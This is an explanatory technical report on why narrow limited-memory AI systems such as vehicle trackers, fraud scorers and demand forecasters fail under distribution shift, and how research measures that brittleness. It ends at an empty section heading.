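# Brittleness of limited-memory AI systems outside their trained task

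## Limited-memory systems and what brittleness means

A limited-memory AI system uses recent observations as well as the current one, but does not permanently learn from them while in use. The term comes from Arend Hintze, a biology and computer science researcher at Michigan State University, who sorted AI into four types in a short article for general readers. The World Economic Forum carried it as *The four types of AI* (2016), and the robotics site Robohub carried it as *Understanding the four types of AI, from reactive robots to self-aware beings* (2016). Unlike limited-memory systems, reactive machines such as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue respond only to the present situation. Hintze expected people to build the other two types later: machines with a "theory of mind" about other agents and machines with self-awareness.

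His example of limited memory in the Robohub text is a self-driving car. The car cannot work out the speed and direction of the vehicles around it from a single moment's data, so it picks out particular objects and monitors them over time. It combines these observations with a built-in representation of lane markings, traffic lights and bends to decide when to change lanes. It does not keep the observations afterwards, so it does not build up experience over years as a human driver does.

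This is a popular classification, not a technical one, and people apply it loosely. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* lists ChatGPT, Siri and self-driving cars under limited memory, but puts Netflix's recommendations under reactive machines, although they draw on a customer's viewing history. The online-course company Coursera credits the four types to Hintze and then says machine-learning models tend to be reactive. Chatbots fit Hintze's description because they use the earlier part of a conversation, but they take on an open-ended range of requests. This report is about narrow systems with a single job, such as tracking vehicles, scoring card payments or forecasting demand.

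### Three kinds of memory

"Memory" can mean three things in a limited-memory system. The learned parameters are the numbers that training adjusts until the system's outputs fit the training data. They hold what the system has retained from months or years of examples, and they stay fixed until an engineer installs a retrained version. The window is the fixed-length stretch of recent data that the system reads at each step, such as the last two seconds of sensor frames. The running state is a set of numbers that summarise the past and change with each new observation.

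An observation drops out of a window completely after a known number of steps, but it usually fades gradually from a running state. Suppose a system keeps an average m of the amounts spent on a card and updates it by m_t = 0.9 m_{t−1} + 0.1 x_t. A purchase starts with a weight of 0.1 in the average and still has a weight of about 0.035 ten purchases later.

A common form describes all of these systems:

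s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

y_t = g(s_t, x_t)

Here x_t is the newest observation, s_t is what the system carries forward between steps, and y_t is its output. The function f updates the state, and g turns the state and observation into an output. If the system uses a window, s_t is the list of the last n observations, and f removes the oldest and adds the newest. Both f and g stay fixed after training, so the system can adjust to new circumstances only through changes in s_t. If g gives poor outputs on an unusual road layout, a month of daily driving on that road will not improve them.

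In a vehicle tracker, x_t is the objects in the latest camera, radar or lidar frame, and s_t holds each vehicle's estimated position, speed and heading. The function g uses these to compute where each vehicle will probably be over the next few seconds.

A card-fraud scorer takes in one payment at a time, with its amount, merchant and place, and s_t holds summaries of the card's recent use, such as the number of purchases in the past hour. The scorer outputs a score, and if the score is above some threshold, the bank blocks the payment or contacts the customer.

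A demand forecaster for an electricity grid reads the latest load and temperature, and s_t holds the past week's readings or a smoothed level and daily pattern computed from them. The forecaster outputs the expected load for the next hour or day.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data the system meets in use. If x is everything the system receives, including history, and y is the correct answer, their joint distribution is P(x, y), which equals both P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y). Different kinds of shift change different factors. A bank might, for example, train a fraud scorer on last year's payments, one in a thousand of which were fraudulent.

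Covariate shift means that P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. For example, the bank signs up many students, and the share of late-night online purchases doubles, but a late-night online purchase of a given kind is just as likely to be fraud as before.

Under label shift, P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not, so outcomes become more or less frequent while the inputs associated with each outcome keep the same distribution. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) defines it this way under an older name, prior probability shift. In the bank's case, a leak of card numbers raises fraud from one payment in 1,000 to one in 200, while thieves go on buying the same things. Suppose one type of purchase is 50 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that such a purchase is fraudulent were 50 to 999 before the leak, a probability of about 5%. They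 are now 50 to 199, or about 20%. The scorer still ranks payments correctly, because the odds of fraud have risen by the same factor for every payment, but it gives this purchase only about a quarter of the correct probability.

Concept drift is a change over time in P(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct outputs. If thieves begin to test stolen card numbers with tiny donations to charities, a kind of payment that was harmless in last year's data becomes a warning sign, and even the scorer's ranking is wrong.

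These categories overlap, since label shift also changes P(y|x), as the arithmetic above shows. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that a single change can satisfy the definitions of both covariate shift and label shift, and removes the ambiguity by requiring that P(x|y) also change in covariate shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "covariate drift" for any change in P(x), and adds "pure" only when P(y|x) stays the same. Researchers who work on data streams often call every kind of change concept drift, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes. Both covariate shift and concept drift can occur in credit scoring, which is similar to fraud scoring, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021), which gives a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy as a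 common example of concept drift.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) is a looser term. Some authors apply it to whole data sets. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), for example, calls test data OOD whenever their P(x, y) differs from that of the training data. Read literally, that would cover almost everything a working system receives. The more useful sense concerns particular inputs, histories or states that the training data covered little or not at all. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) defines this formally: an input is OOD if its probability density under the training distribution is at or below some threshold η. If η is zero, only inputs outside the support are OOD, meaning those that the training distribution could not produce. If η is above zero, which inputs are OOD depends on how the data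 are written down. For example, if the bank records the logarithm of each amount instead of the amount itself, a different set of payments can fall below η, even though the support still contains the same payments.

*Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) adds a case in which each part of an input lies within the training support but the combination does not. This case seems especially relevant to limited-memory systems, because g receives a state and an observation together. For example, the training data may include many cards left unused for six months and many £900 purchases, but no £900 purchase on a card that had been unused for six months.

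### A shift within the task and a demand outside it

A system used outside its training conditions can fail at the task it was trained for, or it can fail because it was given a different task. Tamang and colleagues follow research on transfer learning in distinguishing a domain (the possible inputs and how often each occurs) from a task (the possible answers and the function that links inputs to them).

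Suppose a system for highway traffic predicts whether each nearby car will keep its lane, move left or move right. Heavy rain or denser traffic changes the domain, but one of these three answers is still correct, so it makes sense to measure how often the system gets it right. When a driver reverses into a bay in a car park, none of the answers is correct, and the mistake is using the system there.

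The line is less clear if the predictor outputs positions in metres, since a correct answer then exists in the car park too. In practice, the developer has to draw it. For automated vehicles, developers do this with an operational design domain, which states the roads, weather and speeds in which the vehicle is meant to work. IBM writes that narrow AI cannot perform outside its defined task, which is true more or less by definition. How well such a system does its own task when conditions change is a separate question that has to be answered by measurement.

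### Brittleness as the shape of a curve

The term "brittleness" comes from materials science. In *Brittle System Analysis*, Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh of General Electric describe a brittle system as one that performs very well within its tolerances but declines suddenly and steeply outside them. A ductile system performs less well within its tolerances but degrades gracefully outside them. They define brittleness as the ratio of performance inside the tolerances to performance outside them. In resilience engineering, the study of how systems and organisations cope with surprises, Woods (2016) describes brittleness in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* as a "rapid fall off or collapse of performance" once events push a system past its boundaries. Woods adds that the boundary may be crisp or blurred, and that systems are generally more brittle than the people responsible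 for them realise.

Bush and colleagues' ratio can be the same for gradual and sudden failures. If performance falls in a straight line from full to zero over some range of conditions, the area under the curve is the same as if performance stayed full over half of that range and then dropped to zero at once. The ratio is therefore the same, but an operator would have early warning only in the first case. It is better to keep the whole curve, with distance from training conditions on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical one. Brittleness is then a large loss of performance from a modest departure from training conditions, often without warning. A cliff is a curve on which most of the loss falls within a narrow range of distances. A slope is one on which the loss is spread out, though it can still be brittle if it is steep enough.

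The choices made for each axis can determine whether the curve looks like a cliff. In *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, Tonguz and Taschin (2025) trained an agent to control the traffic lights at a simulated junction modelled on one in Orem, Utah. The agent has a small running state, since its inputs include how long each light has shown its current colour. The researchers used traffic from 7 to 8 a.m. for training and added three other hours of the same day for testing. The table gives the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest single gap between two distributions. Here, the distributions describe how vehicles divide among the junction's movements.

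| Test hour | Distance from training hour | Share of vehicles that got through | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am (training hour) | 0 | 0.98 | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 |

Between the two afternoon hours, the distance hardly changes and throughput falls by four percentage points, but travel time doubles. This is partly because the hours also differ in total traffic, and delays in any queue grow with load. When Tonguz and Taschin varied traffic mix and volume separately, an extra 0.02 of distance reduced throughput by 3.7% on average but increased travel time by 42%. They describe the relation between distance and performance as linear, but also show that this depends on how distance is measured. At a distance of 0.02, the traffic mix already differs from the training mix by a total of 12%, and at 0.12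 by only about twice as much. Their straight line would therefore bend sharply downwards if performance were plotted against total difference.

Performance should also be compared with a baseline, because harder conditions can hurt any method. *Brittle by Design?* (2026) tested learned coordinators in simulated missions that start with a fire. In hotter, drier and windier weather than in training, the coordinators did worse in absolute terms but kept their lead over the baseline methods. The paper does describe coordinators trained on a single scenario as brittle, and it reports brittleness even within one scenario when the fire's starting point varied.

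Whether a given limited-memory system fails abruptly or gradually outside its trained task has to be tested, and the evidence is mixed. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) argued that AI's brittleness is overstated. He degraded a thousand photographs in ten ways, at ten levels of severity each, and ran five image classifiers on them. Accuracy mostly fell gradually, but the pattern depended on the type of damage. Many small patches did more harm than one large patch that hid the same area. These were older classifiers without memory, so the result applies to limited-memory systems such as trackers and fraud scorers only by analogy. Lohn's speech example is closer, since speech arrives as a sequence. The recogniser Deep Speech 2 got about 5% of words wrong on clean read speech and 23% on Indian-accented English, where human listeners got 22% wrong. Lohn concedes that the recogniser's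 training data may have included similar accents.

Other performance curves are less smooth. In *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025), the performance of a model for yearbook portraits stayed almost level on photographs from 1936 until 1966, then dropped sharply, and had partly recovered by 1996. In that case, years since training were evidently a poor measure of how much the photographs differed from the training data.

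The same model's error can also grow differently under different shifts. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) studied a model that, with its parameters fixed, reads a set of worked examples and then predicts a new value, so the examples act as a kind of window. Its normalised error was 0.23 under training conditions. The error rose progressively as the scale of the target values grew, reaching 0.79 at ten times the training scale. When the inputs spread beyond their training range, the error was already 0.77 at a factor of three, and it then stayed close to the error of a model that always predicts zero.

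Error can also grow differently in different models trained on the same data. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) paired each of four standard types of model with 32 data sets on weather, flight delays, hospital waits and share prices, and measured how error changed with the time since training. It grew in 91% of the 128 pairs, gradually in some and abruptly in others. In one data set, a neural network predicted accurately for a year and then began to fail badly, while a ridge regression, a simple linear model, stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues had excluded data sets in which the quantity to predict changed abruptly, so such a change cannot explain the neural network's sudden failure.

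## Why a learned function fails away from its training data

In Vela and colleagues' data, a year of accurate predictions gave no sign that the neural network would fail and the ridge regression would not. Developers usually test a trained model on held-out data, which are examples of the same kind as the training data but not used in training. Neither training nor this test checks the learned function where there are no examples, and its output there depends mostly on the type of model.

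### Beyond the edge of the data

Suppose engineers fit two models to y = x², using many examples with x between 0 and 10, and then use both to predict y at x = 20. The correct answer is 400.

One model is a decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups by yes-or-no questions such as "is x above 9.9?" and outputs the average training answer in each group. Every x above 10 falls into the last group, so the tree outputs about 100 at both x = 20 and x = 2,000. Random forests and boosted trees average or add up the outputs of many trees, so their outputs are also constant above x = 10.

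The other model is a ReLU network, a neural network whose units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. It computes a function made of straight pieces. If it continues from x = 10 in a straight line with the true curve's slope at that point, which is 20, it gives 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 at x = 20.

| x | True value | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
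| 11 | 121 | 100 | 120 |
| 12 | 144 | 100 | 140 |
| 15 | 225 | 100 | 200 |
| 20 | 400 | 100 | 300 |

Neither model's error jumps at x = 10, the edge of the data. In this idealised case, the network's error is (x − 10)², which is tiny just past the edge and grows faster as x increases.

ReLU networks become nearly linear outside their training range. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained them on several curved functions, then fitted straight lines to their outputs beyond the training range, along directions leading straight away from the origin. R², which is 1 for a perfect straight line, was always above 0.99. They also proved that a two-layer network's slope approaches a constant along any such direction, with the difference shrinking in proportion to 1/t at distance t. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps,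 but the same behaviour appeared in experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths.

These networks failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They did well on linear functions, but only when the training data extended in every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input had been constant throughout training, or when some inputs had always had the same sign. A car's next position is its current position plus its speed times the time step, which is linear if the time step is fixed. A vehicle predictor trained on cars moving in all directions might therefore extend the rule to higher speeds. If no car in the training data moved sideways, however, the data don't determine how the network responds to sideways speed.

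Engineers can sometimes build the required non-linearity into the network or its inputs. If they give the network x² as an input, the target in the example above becomes a linear function of that input. Xu and colleagues found that networks with suitable non-linear steps built in could find shortest paths in graphs of sizes and structures absent from training. To use this approach, engineers must know the right form in advance or search for it.

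### A limit on the error, and why it is not a forecast

When nobody knows the true function, it is still possible to limit how much the error can grow. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for classifiers with two possible answers. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution met in use the target, T. For a trained classifier h:

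ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The left side is the share of target cases that h gets wrong. The first term on the right, ε_S(h), is its error on the source, which a developer can estimate from held-out data.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how far the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this type of classifier. Two classifiers of the same type as h may disagree more often on source inputs than on target inputs, or less often, and d is twice the largest such difference for any pair. If a new camera stamps a serial number on every file but no classifier of this type reads it, d stays the same even though every file has changed. The developer can estimate d without knowing the correct answers by training a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more mistakes this classifier makes, the smaller the estimate of d.

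The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier of this type could achieve. Severe concept drift makes λ large even if the inputs look the same as before, because a rule that fits the old answers cannot also fit the new ones.

The proof is short. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree.
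2. They disagree on the target at most ½ d more often than on the source, by the definition of d.
3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

Adding these up gives the bound, because the two errors of h* sum to λ. When the developer estimates d from samples, the bound includes another term that shrinks as the samples grow.

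Suppose a classifier predicts whether the car ahead will change lane, and it is wrong 5% of the time in dry weather. The best separator of dry from rainy inputs misclassifies a quarter of each, which makes d equal to 1. If λ is 0.04, the error in rain is at most 0.05 + 0.5 + 0.04, or 59%. This bound is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss, and it would hold whether the true error in rain was 6% or 50%.

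The bound is loose because d reflects the worst pair of classifiers, and h may be much less sensitive to the change. The developer also cannot calculate λ without correct answers from the target, which are usually missing. The bound is more useful for ruling out a large rise in average error, which cannot happen if ½ d and λ are both small. A sudden rise in average error on a graph therefore requires a jump in one of these two quantities, or a horizontal axis that measures something else, such as years since training. The bound does not rule out failures on individual inputs, because a rare kind of input barely affects an average.

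### Shortcuts

A function can also fail on inputs that look ordinary if it relies on the wrong part of them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that work on held-out data of the same kind as the training data but fail on data that differ systematically from it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to 50%, the rate of random guessing with two classes, because it had used position. It could also have counted white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and the training data did not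 favor shape over either cue. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used the position shortcut.

The same thing happens with real data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there in its predictions. A limited-memory system can also find such cues in its history, such as the car's own previous speed.

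A model that relies entirely on one cue is right exactly as often as the cue is. If the cue matches the correct answer in 95% of training cases but only 70% of new ones, the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70%. If the cue usually indicates the wrong answer, the model does worse than chance. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), standard medical prediction models did worse than chance once the researchers reversed an extremely strong misleading correlation. Average accuracy can thus decline gradually as a cue becomes less reliable, even though the model fails completely in each case where the cue is wrong.

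More data do not necessarily help, because large data sets contain shortcuts too. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that reliance on shortcuts is still quite common across machine-learning benchmarks, and that high average accuracy can hide unacceptable results for some groups. To notice a shortcut before release, developers need examples in which the cue and the answer disagree, but these are scarce because the two usually agree. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested methods for correcting models that use shortcuts. The corrected models performed significantly better on the data used to choose among them than on the test data, probably because the selection data contained so few examples in which the cue and the answer disagreed. There were only two in one task, which was to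 recognise blond hair when gender was the misleading cue.

### Models that tie on held-out data

Some shortcuts improve a model's score on held-out data. Doctors often draw in ink around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier that ignores the ink loses useful information and scores lower. In other cases, a model that avoids the shortcut would score just as well as one that uses it, and which one training produces is more or less accidental. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models can behave very differently under distribution shift.

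One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 a day and fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first case about 30% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 1.5%. Which forecast the fitting procedure produces can depend on its starting values. More early case counts would not show which forecast is right, but knowing from another source how long patients stay infectious would.

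In their main experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs by the same procedure. They changed only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's rank on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its rank on damaged ones.

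Most of the accuracy loss here was common to all the copies. The average fell by 56 points, and the seed moved each copy only a few points above or below that average. The spread also varied with how the images were altered, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers changed the brightness. A larger classifier that was first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs kept 55.5% accuracy on pixelated images, with a spread of 0.8 points.

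Another of their experiments is closer to the systems discussed here because it used recurrent networks, which carry a running state. Using data from 703,782 patients, the networks learned to predict every six hours whether a hospital patient would develop acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours. The researchers trained 15 versions, with five random seeds for each of three types of recurrent unit. On the ordinary test set, the versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines how many cases a model catches with how many of its alarms are correct.

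The researchers then shifted the time of day in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosing the condition. Neither change affects the patient's kidneys, though the removed tests do carry some medical information. The networks' scores fell and differed more from each other, so the networks had been relying partly on hospital routine, some more than others. They did not need to, since a version that never received the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test set in a preliminary test.

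### When accuracy in and out of distribution moves together

There is strong evidence that held-out accuracy is often a good guide to performance elsewhere, although underspecification might suggest otherwise. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data. After they converted the accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line for many shifts.

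| Shift | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected anew | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing a model's settings, the length of training or the amount of training data usually moved it to another point on the same line. The line generally lay below the line of equal accuracy, so the models lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount. The bound of Ben-David and colleagues cannot capture this, because it makes the new accuracy predictable only when the old and new accuracies are nearly equal.

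Miller and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also moves them in a random direction. With many input dimensions, a linear classifier's accuracy then changes approximately as follows, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

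If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy drops to 82%, and one with 99% drops to 95%. Accuracy declines smoothly as the shift gets stronger. A classifier that starts at 95% drops to 88% when the ratio is 0.7, 79% when it is 0.5 and 66% when it is 0.25. The result assumes that the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. If someone picks the direction to exploit a weakness in the classifier, as a fraudster might, the linear relationship can disappear.

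This is consistent with the ResNet experiment. The line describes models whose accuracies differ widely, but the 50 copies were within a fraction of a point of one another, so the line would predict almost no difference between them. A model with higher held-out accuracy is usually a safer choice, but held-out accuracy cannot help choose between models that score about the same.

Even across models of different quality, accuracy on new data does not always rise linearly with accuracy on familiar data. Miller and colleagues report exceptions, including models that looked for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The relationship was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small photographs, with an R² of only 0.44. R² rose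 to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of correlations between pixels as the photographs.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, together with irrelevant inputs, can be enough to reverse the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, so that models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Fraud data contain wrong labels whenever a customer overlooks a fraudulent payment and the bank records it as legitimate.

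The line can also be a product of averaging. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that shifted test sets mix different kinds of examples, and uses a search method to find coherent groups within them on which the line does not hold. For example, a shifted test set might contain 90 ordinary pictures and 10 in which a familiar cue misleads. Model A gets 72 of the ordinary pictures and 6 of the misleading ones right, for 78% overall. Model B gets 80 and 2 right, for 82%. B looks more robust, but it does far worse on the pictures that test whether a model relies on the cue.

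A search for groups on which a model does badly might only collect the hardest examples. To guard against this, the researchers separated out the examples that models most often got wrong, according to MIT's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. Finding such groups still does not show how often a system would encounter them in use.

Good results under one shift may also be a poor guide to results under another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tested language models on several shifted test sets and removed the part of their scores that performance on familiar data could explain. For the same pair of test sets, the remaining scores could rise together for one model and move in opposite directions for another. If the same is true of driving systems, good performance in rain would be weak evidence of good performance in snow.

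Nearly all of this evidence comes from images and text. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applies the same analysis to tables of data, which are closer to payment records. It also compares models by F1, a score that gives more weight to rare outcomes than accuracy does. This matters for fraud because a scorer can miss all of it and still be highly accurate. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a scorer that approves everything is 99.9% accurate.

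### Why a gradual error can look sudden

Most of the errors described so far can grow gradually, but users often see a sudden failure because the system turns a number into an action. Suppose that in the x² example an alarm should sound when y passes 200. The true value reaches 200 at x = 14.1, but the straight-line network does not reach it until x = 15, and the decision tree never does, so its alarm never sounds. Between x = 14.1 and x = 15, the network's output is only 9% to 11% too low, but its alarm stays silent when it should sound.

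Whether overall performance drops suddenly depends on how many cases lie close to the threshold. Suppose a bank blocks payments with a score of at least 0.80, and a change in spending lowers every score by 0.05. If the scores of fraudulent payments were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 before the change, the share the bank catches falls from 40% to 30%. If they all lay between 0.80 and 0.85, it falls from 100% to almost zero. A developer can check for this risk before release by counting the cases near the threshold.

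D'Amour and colleagues observed this effect in networks that predict kidney injury. When they changed the time of day and the blood tests, some risk scores crossed the warning threshold, which reversed the network's decision. The number of reversals differed substantially between two networks trained identically except for their random seed, and most reversals occurred at different moments or in different patients. Such changes could delay or remove a warning.

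The system's confidence need not fall when this happens. A decision tree reports the same confidence at x = 2,000 as at x = 10, because both inputs fall into the same group. A ReLU classifier can become more confident as inputs move further from the training data. It typically computes a score z and converts it into a probability by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If z keeps rising linearly with distance, from 2 to 4 to 8, the probability rises from 88% to 98% to 99.97%, although no training examples support the increase.

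Training can make a model more confident in its wrong answers on unfamiliar data even as its accuracy improves. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) measured a model's perplexity at successive stages of training. Perplexity is high when the model gives the correct answers low probability. On familiar data, perplexity fell as performance rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On out-of-distribution data, the stage with the best accuracy had some of the highest perplexity, because the model had grown more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

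## When the running state leaves the range seen in training

The learned function g takes both the running state and the newest observation as input. If a stream is longer than those used in training, the state can leave the range g was trained on, even when every observation is ordinary.

Take a state that consists of one number, starts at zero and follows this rule:

h_t = 0.99 h_{t−1} + x_t

Suppose every observation x_t is 1, both in training and in use. After n steps, the state is 100 × (1 − 0.99^n).

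| Steps | State |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 39.5 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 200 | 86.6 |
| 500 | 99.3 |

The state settles at 100. If the engineers train on 50-step streams, g gets examples only of states from 0 to 39.5. Beyond 39.5, g has to extrapolate, as the models fitted to y = x² did beyond x = 10. Monitoring the observations would not reveal this, since they are always 1.

Here the state moves away from training conditions gradually and only up to a limit. How far it moves depends on how slowly old inputs fade from it compared with the length of the training streams. With a multiplier of 0.9 instead of 0.99, the state would reach 9.95 within 50 steps and settle at 10, so training would cover almost the whole range. With a multiplier of 1, the state would be a running total and would grow without limit.

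### The unexplored states hypothesis

*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) studies this problem in language models that predict the next token (a word or part of a word). These models compress everything they have read into a state of fixed size, using the update h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t. In the example above, the state is a single number, with A = 0.99 and B = 1. These models can in principle run forever, but their predictions often get much worse on sequences longer than those seen in training.

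According to the unexplored states hypothesis, a model fails on long sequences if its training covered only some of the distributions of states that would arise if it ran indefinitely. With enough training, the model overfits to the states seen in training and performs poorly on others.

In the 130-million-parameter version of Mamba-2, a recurrent language model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the standard deviation of the state at position 8,192 was almost twice that at position 2,048. The inputs are unlikely to be the cause, because text late in a document is statistically much like text near the beginning. The change came from particular components of the state, while most stayed steady. Models that the researchers had repaired sometimes had even larger values, but the spread of those values hardly changed after position 2,048, so large values were not themselves the problem.

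The researchers also measured how much old text affects a prediction, which they call effective remembrance. They ran the model on the whole text, then again without the first t tokens. Effective remembrance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of next-token probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a model gives two possible words probabilities of 70% and 30% with the whole text, and 50% each without the beginning, its effective remembrance is 0.2.

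Removing the first few tokens of an 8,192-token input substantially changed the predictions of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, although tokens that early should hardly affect the next word. A system that read only the last 2,048 tokens would not have this problem, because each window would be as long as a training sequence. A recurrent model has no simple way to remove old tokens from its state, and in this model they interfered with the handling of recent ones.

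Buitrago Ruiz and Gu tested an 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 at successive stages of training on 1,024-token sequences. It failed on longer sequences only after training on at least 7.5 times as much text as the Chinchilla scaling laws, a common guide, recommend for a model of that size. Developers often train past this recommendation to improve performance, so a model can get better at its training length while getting worse on longer sequences.

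To repair the models, the researchers trained them for 100 extra steps, starting from states other than zero. They compared four kinds of starting state and tested the models on sequences of up to 32,000 tokens.

| Starting state in the extra training | 370M parameters | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Noise with the mean and variance of real final states | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
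| Final state of a different sequence ("state passing") | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| Final state of the preceding part of the same text | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |

After 500 training steps with state passing, about 0.1% of the original training budget, models trained on 2,000-token sequences worked on 128,000-token sequences. The starting state was still zero in a tenth of cases so that the models could also begin without history.

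The repair worked better the more closely the starting states resembled real ones, which supports the hypothesis. State passing taught the models to read unfamiliar states, but it also changed how they updated the state, so that its spread stayed steady on long sequences. Part of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the state within the range seen in training.

A model could also pass these tests by ignoring old text, so the researchers tried tasks that require using it. One task was to copy 300-character sequences after training on sequences of 50 to 100 characters. State passing raised accuracy from 27% to 47%, still less than half.

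These are language models, and Buitrago Ruiz and Gu leave most other kinds of data to future work, so applying the result to vehicle trackers or fraud scorers is an inference. It seems most plausible when a state changes slowly and the system runs much longer than its training streams, as with a fraud scorer trained on the first year of each card's history and then used on ten-year-old cards. The inference seems weaker for a tracker that follows each car for a few seconds, because it would rarely run longer than its training examples.

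Long streams do not always produce states unseen in training. *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration* (2026) trained small recurrent networks to add up a stream of digits and report the last digit of the total. Only ten answers are possible, and short streams cover all of them. Six of ten networks trained on streams of 5 to 20 digits made no errors even at 100,000 times the training length. Another network's accuracy dropped to 67.6% in a single step after about 2,700 digits and stayed there. The digits were as random after the drop as before it, so the drop could not have been predicted from the inputs. A test on 2,000 digits, 100 times the longest training stream, would have ended too early to detect it.

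Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, explains recurrent models' failures on long sequences differently. A model learns what to store from a training signal that runs backwards from a late error to the earlier state that caused it, and this signal can fade or become uninformative on the way. When Jiang stopped the signal from crossing between blocks of 128 tokens in a task that required models to recall stored pairs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 0.6%. Rescaling the signal during training improved performance at up to 128 times the training length. The two explanations are compatible, since a model may both fail to store what it will need later and misread states not seen in training.

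### Unfamiliar states and forgotten ones

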